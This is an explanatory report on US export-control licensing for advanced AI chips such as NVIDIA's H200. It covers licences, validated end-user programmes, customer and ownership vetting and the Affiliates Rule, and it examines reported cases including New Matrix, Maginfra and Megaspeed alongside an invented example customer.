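# Licensing approved customers for advanced AI chips, and how far end-use declarations can be relied on

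## What approved-customer licences are and what they assume

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer abroad. Governments have long required licences for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States began requiring them for sales to China of the most powerful chips used in artificial intelligence (AI), and it later extended the requirement to many other countries. Officials consider who the buyer is, who owns it, what it plans to use the chips for and how it will guard them, and they approve some applications. A buyer that has passed this vetting is an approved customer, whether it has a licence for one order or a standing authorisation that covers many.

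The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. The phrase "approved customers" comes from a presidential announcement. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), President Donald Trump said on 8 December 2025 that the H200, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA, could go to approved customers in China. Under the rule that BIS issued five weeks later to carry this out, exporters must make specified certifications about a buyer, and officials then decide each application on its own facts. The rule does not create a list of approved companies.

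### Why the chips need a licence

BIS gave its reasons for restricting advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The chips, and supercomputers built from them, help states develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of all of these. BIS also judged that China wanted the chips partly to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it added cyber-espionage and disinformation to these concerns.

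The opposing worry is commercial. When BIS took comments on the first controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign makers, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. In January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, similarly argued that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Vetting customers is an attempt to get the sales without the military risk.

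Officials cannot tell from a chip what it will be used for. The same H200 can be used to analyse X-rays for a hospital one week and to train a targeting model the next. Officials therefore ask for an end-use declaration, a statement by the buyer or exporter of who will use the goods, where and for what. If the goods then go to an unauthorised user, place or purpose, this is called diversion.

### Exports, reexports and in-country transfers

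BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines the events that can require a licence. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, as when a server maker flies H200s from California to Malaysia. The term also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which matters less for finished chips. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when the Malaysian buyer sends the servers on to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer is a change in end use or end user within one foreign country. The Malaysian buyer makes one by selling the servers to a firm across town. As the definition is worded, the buyer also makes one by keeping the servers and putting them to a new use. Servers that only pass through Malaysia on their way to China count as an export to China.

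US-origin items stay "subject to the EAR" wherever in the world they are. The same applies to certain foreign-made items that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, which is how US export rules reach chips made abroad. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

The party that moves the goods applies for the licence, which for an export is usually the chip company, a server maker or a distributor. The customer need not file anything itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to ask the "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the chips, how it screens its own customers, and to give BIS the answer. Much of what officials read about a buyer therefore comes from the buyer itself, through the exporter. But the exporter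 cannot ignore signs that contradict the buyer's account. Where a duty under the EAR depends on "knowledge", that includes being aware that a fact is highly probable, as well as actually knowing it.

BIS and other agencies then review the application according to a stated policy. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence unless something counts against the application. A presumption of denial is the reverse, and case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. Since January 2026, an H200 shipped from the United States to a buyer in China has qualified for case-by-case review if the exporter makes the required certifications. Shipping the same chip to the same buyer from a third country, or reselling it inside China, still faces a presumption of denial.

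### Which buyers and which chips

Much of the system depends on Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. China is one of them, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that for export-control purposes China includes Hong Kong. BIS adds Macau by name. A sale needs a licence if it is to one of these places, or if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) has its headquarters in one. A Malaysian data centre owned by a Beijing group therefore counts, for this purpose, as a Chinese buyer.

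Each controlled item has a classification number. 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so a loose H200 falls under 3A090 and a server full of H200s under 4A090. To compare the power of chips BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Including it puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, higher-precision arithmetic on the same scale.

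For the main version of the H200, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is twice the number the formula needs. On the chip's datasheet NVIDIA (2023) marks the figure "with sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros in a model fall in a suitable pattern. The older H100 has the same headline figure, and there NVIDIA spells out that the rates are half as high without sparsity. TPP counts dense arithmetic, where the chip skips nothing:

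3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same TPP. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity, half of that is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the EAR, the applicant adds up the TPP of every chip in an order, so 1,000 H200s come to 15,832,000.

TPP leaves out much that affects a chip's performance, including memory bandwidth. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35, and NVIDIA says the H200 runs some language models up to twice as fast. The January 2026 rule limits both memory bandwidth and TPP.

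### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS released the first controls, which targeted China and created new classifications for advanced chips (3A090) and the computers that contain them. In October 2023, BIS rewrote 3A090 and extended the licence requirement to more countries, chiefly to stop the chips reaching China by other routes. Buyers in most of the added countries could expect approval, while buyers in China and companies elsewhere with a Chinese ultimate parent could expect refusal.

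In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system with added controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS said the rule aimed to regulate the global spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it has never been enforced. But the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in January 2026 that its text was still in the regulations.

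The "approved customers" announcement came in December 2025, with a condition that the US government receive 25% of the revenue. Two measures carried it out in January 2026: the rule that opened case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, and a 25% tariff on such chips passing through the United States to customers abroad. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for chips bound for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

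According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an executive order of 29 September replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in federal usage. BIS therefore uses "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule for the same hardware as before. Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

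### What an approval takes for granted

Officials approve a customer based on evidence from one point in time, but the chips then run for years. The approval remains useful only if the customer's ownership stays as declared, its statement of how the chips will be used is true, and its possession of the chips is a reasonable indication of who uses them and for what.

The assumption about possession is the least obvious. Most of the licensing system governs the movement of physical goods, and a limit on the chips a customer possesses restrains computing only to the extent that the customer also uses them or controls whoever does. With remote access, people can use chips over a network without possessing them. BIS conceded this problem when it presented the November rule, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as a way to bring remote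 access into line with its existing controls on physical shipment.

Even where the possessor of the chips is also their user, a count of chips is a loose measure of computing, because TPP is a rate and the total also depends on how long the chips run. At full theoretical speed, a limit of 1,000 H200s allows about 5 × 10²⁴ dense 8-bit operations in thirty days and about 6 × 10²⁵ in a year.

Each assumption can fail while the other two hold, as an invented customer illustrates. Selasih Compute, owned by a Malaysian family, runs a data centre in Malaysia. It obtains 1,000 H200s under a licence after declaring that it will use half for its own medical-imaging software and rent the other half to commercial clients.

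Suppose everything in the declaration is true and stays true, but after eighteen months the family sells 60% of Selasih's shares to a group headquartered in Shenzhen. The same engineers still do the same work for the same clients. A new application to ship chips to Selasih would now face a presumption of denial. But it is at least doubtful that the share sale counts as an in-country transfer of the chips already there, because the same company still holds them for the same use.

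Or suppose that the family keeps its shares, and that Selasih never had an imaging product and never meant to look for clients. Its own staff run all 1,000 chips on missile simulations for a foreign arms maker, under a contract it signed before the exporter applied for the licence. Ownership is stable and Selasih uses the chips itself, but its declaration was false.

In a last version, the family keeps its shares and Selasih does what it declared. A year after delivery, it gains a new commercial client, a Beijing company that rents 500 of the chips over the network to train a language model. The company possesses no H200s, so a limit on its holdings would not affect it. The 500 chips come to about 7.9 million TPP, which alone is below the November rule's licensing threshold of 12 million, and the client could rent as much again from another operator.

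Real cases are seldom this distinct. A buyer that ships its servers on to a third country has usually both lied about the use and given up custody. But in all three versions here, the chips stay in the building, and an official who visited Selasih and counted them would find all 1,000 H200s. The sale would show up in a share register, the missile work in a contract or in the programs running on the machines, and the Beijing client in Selasih's billing records.

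## Choosing the form of approval

BIS could allow chip exports to Selasih Compute, the invented Malaysian company, in several ways. It could license a single order. It could write a licence exception, which lets exporters ship without applying if the shipment meets published conditions. It could make Selasih a validated end user, a named foreign company that may receive listed goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Or the American and Malaysian governments could agree terms, which BIS would implement through licences or a regulation.

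| Form of approval | What officials vet | When they vet again | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | One proposed sale: the goods, the parties and the use | At the next application | The exporter, and the buyer if it gave false information |
| Licence exception | A type of shipment, but no individual buyer | When they revise the rule | The exporter, which decides whether its shipment qualifies |
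| Validated end user | A company and its sites | At no fixed date, though reports and site reviews continue | The company, for its certificate and conditions; the exporter, for staying within the authorisation |
| Agreement between governments | The host government, and usually some named companies | When either government reopens the terms | The companies, under US rules; the host government, only diplomatically |

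### Licences and licence exceptions

The exporter that receives a licence must keep to its conditions, and a buyer that lied to obtain it has also violated the EAR. A licence for one transaction generally lasts four years under the EAR, and the exporter can ship the approved quantity in batches. The last batch may be shipped on the basis of a judgement made nearly four years earlier.

Under a licence exception, officials decide in advance which kinds of shipment are safe enough, and the exporter decides whether its own shipment qualifies. Nobody in government looks at the buyer before the chips leave. If the exporter wrongly decides that its shipment qualifies, it has exported without a required licence.

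The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders, called Low Processing Performance. Its limit was 26.9 million TPP, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit allowed 1,699 of them, and Selasih's order of 1,000 would have qualified on size. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that BIS removed this exception in November 2026. Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept another exception, for the manufacture of advanced chips.

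An exemption in the November rule works in much the same way. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. The first monthly reports were due on 1 December, according to Gayed. A data centre next door to Selasih can therefore receive chips without the licence Selasih needs if its parent has its headquarters in the United States.

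### How a company becomes a validated end user

The validated end user (VEU) programme is older than the chip controls. Until October 2024 it covered only buyers in China and India, and BIS now calls that original version General VEU.

The End-User Review Committee decides after BIS receives a written request. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the departments of State, Defense and Energy (BIS, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers*, 2024). The committee considers the company's record under US export controls, its ability to follow the programme's rules, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and its agreement to let US officials review its sites.

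If the committee approves, BIS sends the company a letter that lists the permitted goods and any conditions. BIS also adds the company to a published list in the EAR, and exporters can then ship the permitted goods to it. Before its first shipment, an exporter must obtain a certificate from the company about the end use and the company's compliance with the programme, and keep it on file. The committee can later amend or remove the company's entry.

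Validated end-user authorisation puts more of the responsibility on the customer than an ordinary licence does. Under a licence, the exporter largely passes on what its buyer has told it, whereas a validated end user has accepted conditions directly from the US government and signed its own certificate. But the authorisation covers only the goods the company itself receives, and it needs separate permission to send them on to a third party in another country.

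### What the Data Center version added

The original Validated End User (VEU) programme had no special provisions for data centres, which may rent their machines to hundreds of tenants, whereas a factory usually runs the machines it imports. BIS added such provisions on 2 October 2024 in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, which created Data Center VEU for countries where advanced chips need a licence, except those in Country Group D:5.

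Applicants must list their current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it or circumstances are exceptional. They must describe any business they do with organisations on US sanctions and military end-user lists. For every site, they must explain how they guard the building and which employees can access the machines, in person or over the network. Their security plan must cover logging, personnel and incident reporting, and cloud providers must also include how they manage their tenants' identities and access. Applicants also need a supply-chain plan for keeping out prohibited vendors and technology.

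Applicants must also submit a technology control plan that describes how much computing each end use requires. The plan may be the most useful document in the file for anyone who later doubts the end-use declaration. If Selasih wrote that its imaging software needs 500 H200s, officials can ask why 1,000 are running it.

BIS told interested companies that their governments would need to assure the Commerce and State departments that the technology would be used safely and securely. The press release described such assurances only as something the programme "may include". Officials also consider the host country's own export controls.

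BIS tailors the conditions to the risk. Its examples include barring access by people who work for countries of concern or for companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. Another is a commitment not to provide computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern. This commitment restricts the supply of computing power rather than custody of the chips, and BIS proposed it two years before it wrote the remote-access rule of November 2026.

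After approval, the operator reports to BIS every six months. Depending on the terms of the authorisation, the report covers the chips in stock, when they arrived and who received them, how the operator uses its computing capacity, and who its current customers are. US officials can review the records on site. The operator may move chips within the country only between its own authorised locations, whereas General VEU permits in-country transfers more broadly.

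These duties would reveal some of Selasih's three failures more reliably than others. The Beijing client that rents 500 chips would appear in the next customer list if Selasih filled it in honestly. The missile work probably would not appear in any report, because Selasih describes its own use and has already lied about it once. To detect that work, a reviewer on site would have to find the contract or recognise the programs. BIS did not list changes of ownership among the report contents, so the family's sale of its shares to the Shenzhen group might not be reported, although an approval letter could require it.

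### The variants of January 2025 and what survives

The AI Diffusion Rule split Data Center VEU into Universal VEU and National VEU. Universal VEU was for companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries. It let them build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries on a single authorisation, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. National VEU was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, but it covered only specified locations.

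Both the universal and national forms of approval capped computing power. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), describes geographic allocations of total processing performance (TPP) for universal holders and cumulative allocations for national ones. Applicants had to own their computing capacity. If they could not vouch for everything in the application, they had to name the other firms involved in running the data centre.

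Universal status would have relied more heavily on a single vetting than any other form of approval, because officials would have judged a company once and then let it choose its countries, within the allocations. The October 2024 version tied approval to named locations and their host governments.

Both variants were removed along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. General VEU appears to be unaffected, since it predates that rule and neither BIS nor Morrison Foerster lists it among the provisions removed.

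It is less clear whether Data Center VEU is still available. BIS says the rescission undoes the AI Diffusion Rule's regulatory changes. An earlier rule created Data Center VEU, so on that description the October 2024 version should be back in force. Gayed supports this reading in one passage, where he writes that BIS erased the programme's caps, but contradicts it in another, where he writes that BIS removed the Data Center framework from section 748.15 of the EAR. BIS's description is the better evidence, but it is a summary and does not settle the point. An operator that wants the status would have to check the current section 748.15.

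### Negotiated approvals in the Gulf

The best-known approvals of recent years began as diplomatic negotiations. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

The first approvals for the Gulf companies themselves were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which belong to the generation of NVIDIA chips after the H200. The department made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but did not detail them in its announcement. Outsiders can therefore compare the approved quantities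 with what the companies later install, but cannot tell what the companies promised about tenants, staff or inspections.

In July 2026 the US gave the UAE something closer to a standing exemption. The UAE's government and a group of approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The group includes G42, the cloud company Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. The change did not extend to Saudi Arabia, so Humain did not benefit.

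A licence sets a quantity, as the licence for 35,000 chips did. When an export needs no licence, BIS receives no application and no official sets a quantity for that buyer. Some control remains, because the remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to data centres wherever they are. According to BIS, an operator in the UAE generally needs a licence to start renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

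Freifeld reports that Commerce's reasons for the July change, stated in the rule itself, included decades of cooperation against Iran and its proxies, the UAE's part in the American and Israeli military operation against Iran that began in February, US-UAE trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These are reasons to trust or reward a government, but they have little bearing on whether Core42 will check its tenants properly.

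In the same rule, BIS commits to "favorably review" applications for chips and servers involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in the UAE, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had earlier used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick should testify about it and about any risk to national security. Whatever its motive, BIS has stated its leaning before seeing the particular order, site or use.

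Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argues that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary on the July change inaccurate, as Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. His company is one of the main beneficiaries of the change. The UAE may well supervise its companies closely to protect its standing in Washington, but the published terms do not let anyone outside the two governments check whether it does.

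If the prediction is wrong, BIS has fewer remedies against a state than against a company. It can fine an exporter or a data centre operator, but not a foreign state. In the November rule, BIS said it would consider four measures for countries that tolerate evasion of the new controls: import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system, and Entity List designations for the foreign parties involved. Using these against the UAE, a military partner and major investor, would also harm US interests, as the UAE presumably knows.

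Officials considered applying bargains of this kind more widely. A draft rule would have required foreign companies to invest in return for access to AI hardware, but the government withdrew it in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. An official told Reuters that the rule had never got beyond an early draft.

### The European Union's approach

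The European Union (EU) divides its approvals in a similar way. Under its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, an individual authorisation covers one exporter and one foreign end user. A global authorisation lets one exporter send a type of goods to several users or countries. A general authorisation lets any exporter that meets its conditions send listed goods to listed destinations, so it resembles an American licence exception.

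For longer periods, the EU relies mainly on an exporter within its own jurisdiction, who must normally run an internal compliance programme to hold a global authorisation, while the VEU programme relies on a customer abroad. A European authority can inspect and punish an exporter more easily than a customer abroad, but it learns about the customer at second hand. The EU's individual and global authorisations also normally expire after two years at most, while VEU status has no fixed end date.

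### What a standing approval saves and what it risks

BIS argued that under Data Center VEU an operator would meet strict requirements once, at the start, and exporters would then ship under a general authorisation instead of many separate licences. To illustrate what this saves and puts at risk, suppose that Selasih buys 1,000 H200s every six months for four years, and that the family sells control to the Shenzhen group just after the fourth delivery.

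With a licence for each order, officials carry out eight reviews. If the fifth application discloses the new owner, it faces a presumption of denial, and the last 4,000 chips probably never ship. With a standing approval, officials carry out only one full review, and the last 4,000 chips go to a Chinese-owned company unless a report, a site review or Selasih itself reveals the sale. In both cases, the first 4,000 chips have already been delivered.

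Reviewing a buyer eight times is not necessarily eight times as effective as reviewing it once. Officials may look less carefully the sixth time, and an ordinary application may lack anything comparable to the security plan and customer list that Data Center VEU requires. If a buyer places a single large order, officials have no second application to examine, so six-monthly reports and site reviews give them more chances to notice a change than a licence without such conditions.

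BIS could get some of the benefits of both forms by giving a standing approval an end date. With a two-year limit like Europe's, Selasih's approval would have come up for renewal in month 24, when its fifth order was due, and officials would have done two full reviews over the four years instead of eight.

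## Checking who the customer is and who owns it

Every form of approval depends on someone establishing that Selasih Compute exists and that a Malaysian family really owns it. The exporter usually checks first, because the answers determine whether it needs a licence, and BIS checks again if it receives an application. The checks, in rough order of increasing effort, are whether the company legally exists, whether it has premises and staff, whether its name is on a restricted-party list, who owns it, and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

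### What each check can miss

A company register gives a firm's date of incorporation, its officers and usually its shareholders, but an entry proves little more than that somebody filed the papers. Even the date needs care. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that in 2023 Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia. But the company's filings go back to 2015, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It was called 7Road International until March 2023, and 7Road is a Chinese gaming and cloud company. An exporter that searched only for "Megaspeed" would have missed the company's history under its earlier name.

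The next check is whether anybody is at the address. The exporter can ask for a lease, a payroll and photographs, or send someone. It can also roughly check the order against the buyer's electricity supply. H200s usually come in servers of eight, and each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so Selasih's 1,000 chips would fill 125 servers and need roughly 1.3 megawatts before cooling. A buyer with no contract for that much electricity will not be running the chips where it says. But a visitor may wrongly suspect a customer whose registered address is just an accountant's office, which is common and legal. A visitor may also wrongly clear a real, staffed data centre that is working for somebody the exporter has never heard of.

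The exporter then compares the names of the buyer, its directors and its shareholders with the US government's lists. The most important is the Entity List, but the Military End-User List and the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons also matter. A free government search tool covers all three. The search matches names, so it misses a business that has changed its name. BIS put Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, on the Entity List in 2023. Inspur's California operation then became Aivres and kept the same offices and workforce, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Aivres itself is not on the Entity List. Asia Times, drawing on the same investigation, reports that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February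 2026.

To trace ownership, the exporter asks who the customer's shareholders are, then who their shareholders are, and so on until it reaches people, a government or a widely held public company. Many registers record only the legal holder, so if a cousin holds the shares for somebody else under a private agreement, genuine paperwork will name the wrong owner. A list of shareholders also does not show who lent the company money or who has contracted to use all its machines, and either may have more say over the chips than the shareholders do.

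The last check is where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule also applies this test to companies that rent computing, so data centres now have reason to check their own clients' parent companies. The test is weak because a founder can set up a parent company in Singapore in a few days and keep running the business from Shanghai. This common practice is called "Singapore-washing", and AsiaOne explains that Chinese firms do it to reduce the risks of tension between China and the United States. Some of these firms have really moved, but an exporter that checks only the registered office cannot tell which ones.

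### The Affiliates Rule

For most of its history the Entity List restricted the companies named on it. A subsidiary was a separate legal person, and an exporter could generally sell to it, with some caution, unless BIS had listed it too. BIS changed this with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. As the law firm memorandum Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* (2025) explains, the rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. "Listed" here covers the Entity List, the Military End-User List and certain Treasury sanctions. The test comes down to a sum:

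combined stake = shares held by listed parties + shares held by companies that the rule already restricts

The restrictions apply if the combined stake is at least 50%.

Suppose that two Chinese companies on the Entity List buy into Selasih, one taking 30% and the other 25%, while the family keeps 45%. Their combined stake is 55%, so Selasih needs the same licences as a listed company. This holds even if the two investors have no dealings with each other and neither alone can outvote the family. If BIS applies different restrictions to the two investors, the stricter set applies to Selasih.

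Now suppose that a single listed company buys 49% of Selasih and nobody else on a list holds any shares. That stake is too small for the rule to restrict Selasih, even if the other 51% belongs to dozens of small investors who never vote, so that the listed company in practice picks the board. But BIS treats a large minority holding, or directors who also sit on a listed company's board, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before it ships.

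The same calculation applies to chains of companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains that a company restricted because of its owners also counts as a restricted owner of other companies. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 60% of Selasih, the restrictions reach Selasih, although the listed company's economic interest is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If the listed company then sells 11% of the holding company's shares, cutting its stake to 49%, the restrictions lift from both the holding company and Selasih, even if the holding company owns all of Selasih. The exporter may never hear of such a sale.

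The rule puts this risk on the exporter. An exporter that knows a foreign buyer has any listed owner must work out the percentage or apply for a licence. Squire Patton Boggs notes that a breach does not depend on the exporter's knowledge, so an exporter that misses a hidden 50% stake has broken the rule even if it searched honestly. BIS conceded that its screening tool would no longer be a complete guide.

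Aivres would have been outside the rule for two reasons. It is an American company, and the rule covers only foreign affiliates. Inspur also owns only a third of Aivres's parent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*.

The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule will come back into force then unless BIS postpones it again.

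Suspending the Affiliates Rule leaves a narrower gap for advanced chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test still covers a company that a listed Beijing group owns outright. The gap remains for companies with mixed ownership. Listed investors own 30% and 25% of Selasih and a Malaysian family owns 45%, so it is not obvious that Selasih has a Chinese ultimate parent. The Affiliates Rule would settle the matter by adding up the listed investors' shares, which total 55%.

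The suspension also leaves officials free to consider a buyer's listed affiliates when they review a licence application. They had that opportunity with two Chinese companies whose addresses reporters later visited.

### New Matrix and Maginfra

New Matrix and Maginfra are openly Chinese, so it was clear without tracing a hidden parent company that sales to them required a licence. The US government approved both. New Matrix is one of about two dozen Chinese companies to have passed the review. Its role was to build H200s into servers for training and running AI models.

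In November 2026, New York Times reporters visited New Matrix's registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish version of their report, describes a hollow grey building with wires hanging where the ceiling lights should be (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026). The building's directory did not list the company, and property managers said they had never seen the company in their records, according to *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, a Taiwanese summary of the findings (彭, 2026). New Matrix was about seventeen months old and had left almost no online trace of doing business in China. In September, the newspaper had found Maginfra's registered office apparently deserted too.

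An empty registered office is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies often register at one address and work at another. New Matrix's licence file, which is not public, may list a factory elsewhere. But a company that assembles servers needs a production line somewhere, and neither company has shown where its line is or answered the newspaper's questions.

The reports also tie each company to a Chinese business under US restrictions. Chinese company records connect New Matrix's owner with Wise Road, a private equity fund that the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2024. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a short digest of the same investigation, identifies the founder as Li Bin and also links him to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group. Two analysts suggested that companies related to the fund may have set up New Matrix as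 a front, an inference that no government has confirmed. A founder's connection with a fund may mean that the fund finances and directs the new company, or only that someone from the chip industry started another chip company.

Maginfra's documented link to Inspur is an overlap in patents and staff, from which analysts infer that it may be an Inspur offshoot. The overlap is stronger evidence for this than a founder's contacts would be, because unrelated companies do not usually share patents and employees. However, a joint project or the sale of a business unit could produce the same pattern.

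Neither connection would necessarily trigger the Affiliates Rule if it were in force. The rule adds up shareholdings, so shared staff and patents would not count. The reports on New Matrix give no percentage for any stake Wise Road holds. An exporter that knew a customer had a listed shareholder would have to find out the size of the stake, but one that knew only of a founder's connections would have a warning sign and no clear duty to work out ownership percentages.

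The Commerce Department replied that it carefully assesses the national security risk of every application. It also cited $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 enforcement staff hired in 2026. The penalties and hiring relate to violations in general and do not show what reviewers knew about an empty building outside Beijing. NVIDIA said that it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology, but this argument concerns motive and does not clarify who the two buyers are.

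Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either the department or NVIDIA was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the licence terms. The findings are relevant to how good the vetting was, but by the time of the November report, prosecutors had charged nobody and no public evidence showed that H200s approved for New Matrix had gone to an unauthorised user.

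### Megaspeed

The government never formally approved Megaspeed as a customer. When Megaspeed began buying in bulk in mid-2024, a sale of advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore needed a licence only if the buyer fell under the headquarters test. No official had to review the company first. Billions of dollars in sales depended on whether NVIDIA and its server makers classed Megaspeed as Singaporean or Chinese.

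The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) traced the Nvidia customer Megaspeed to 7Road, whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split off its Singapore operation in 2023, and that operation became Megaspeed. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, was its managing director for the first eight months. She had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road. In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) also used corporate records to identify a network of companies connecting Megaspeed with past Chinese state investment.

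On paper, Megaspeed's Chinese ownership ended in 2023. Its sole shareholder is now Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October of that year, and both companies have the same Singaporean citizen as a director. The New York Times describes Megaspeed's owner as a shell company belonging to this director. Reporters found an accounting firm at the shell company's address, and its employees did not know how to reach him. Business records and his social media account indicated that he was in Shanghai.

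The new owner appeared in October 2023, the same month that BIS extended the licence requirement to companies outside China with a Chinese ultimate parent. The timing is consistent with an attempt to get around the rule, but also with a separation that 7Road had begun in March, and the records do not show anyone's motive.

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. Malaysian trade records show more than 200 shipments of restricted NVIDIA technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. About half of that came in the first three months. The address on the shipping records was a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. A year later, the newspaper put purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate at at least $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence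 Report* (2026).

Most of the shipments in the 2025 investigation came from Aivres, a California company with a listed Chinese shareholder in its ownership chain. The buyer was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had recently belonged to a Chinese one. The formal ownership of both companies was permitted, but the purchases would have broken US law if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary.

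Megaspeed placed the chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, which appeared to serve customers in China remotely. A human resources manager at the Singapore office, where a reporter found two people at work, said that most of the clients were Chinese and that most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited. The company's filings, as AsiaOne reports them, list only two officers, both Singapore citizens. The manager may have been using "directors" loosely for senior managers, in which case the filings did not name the people running the company.

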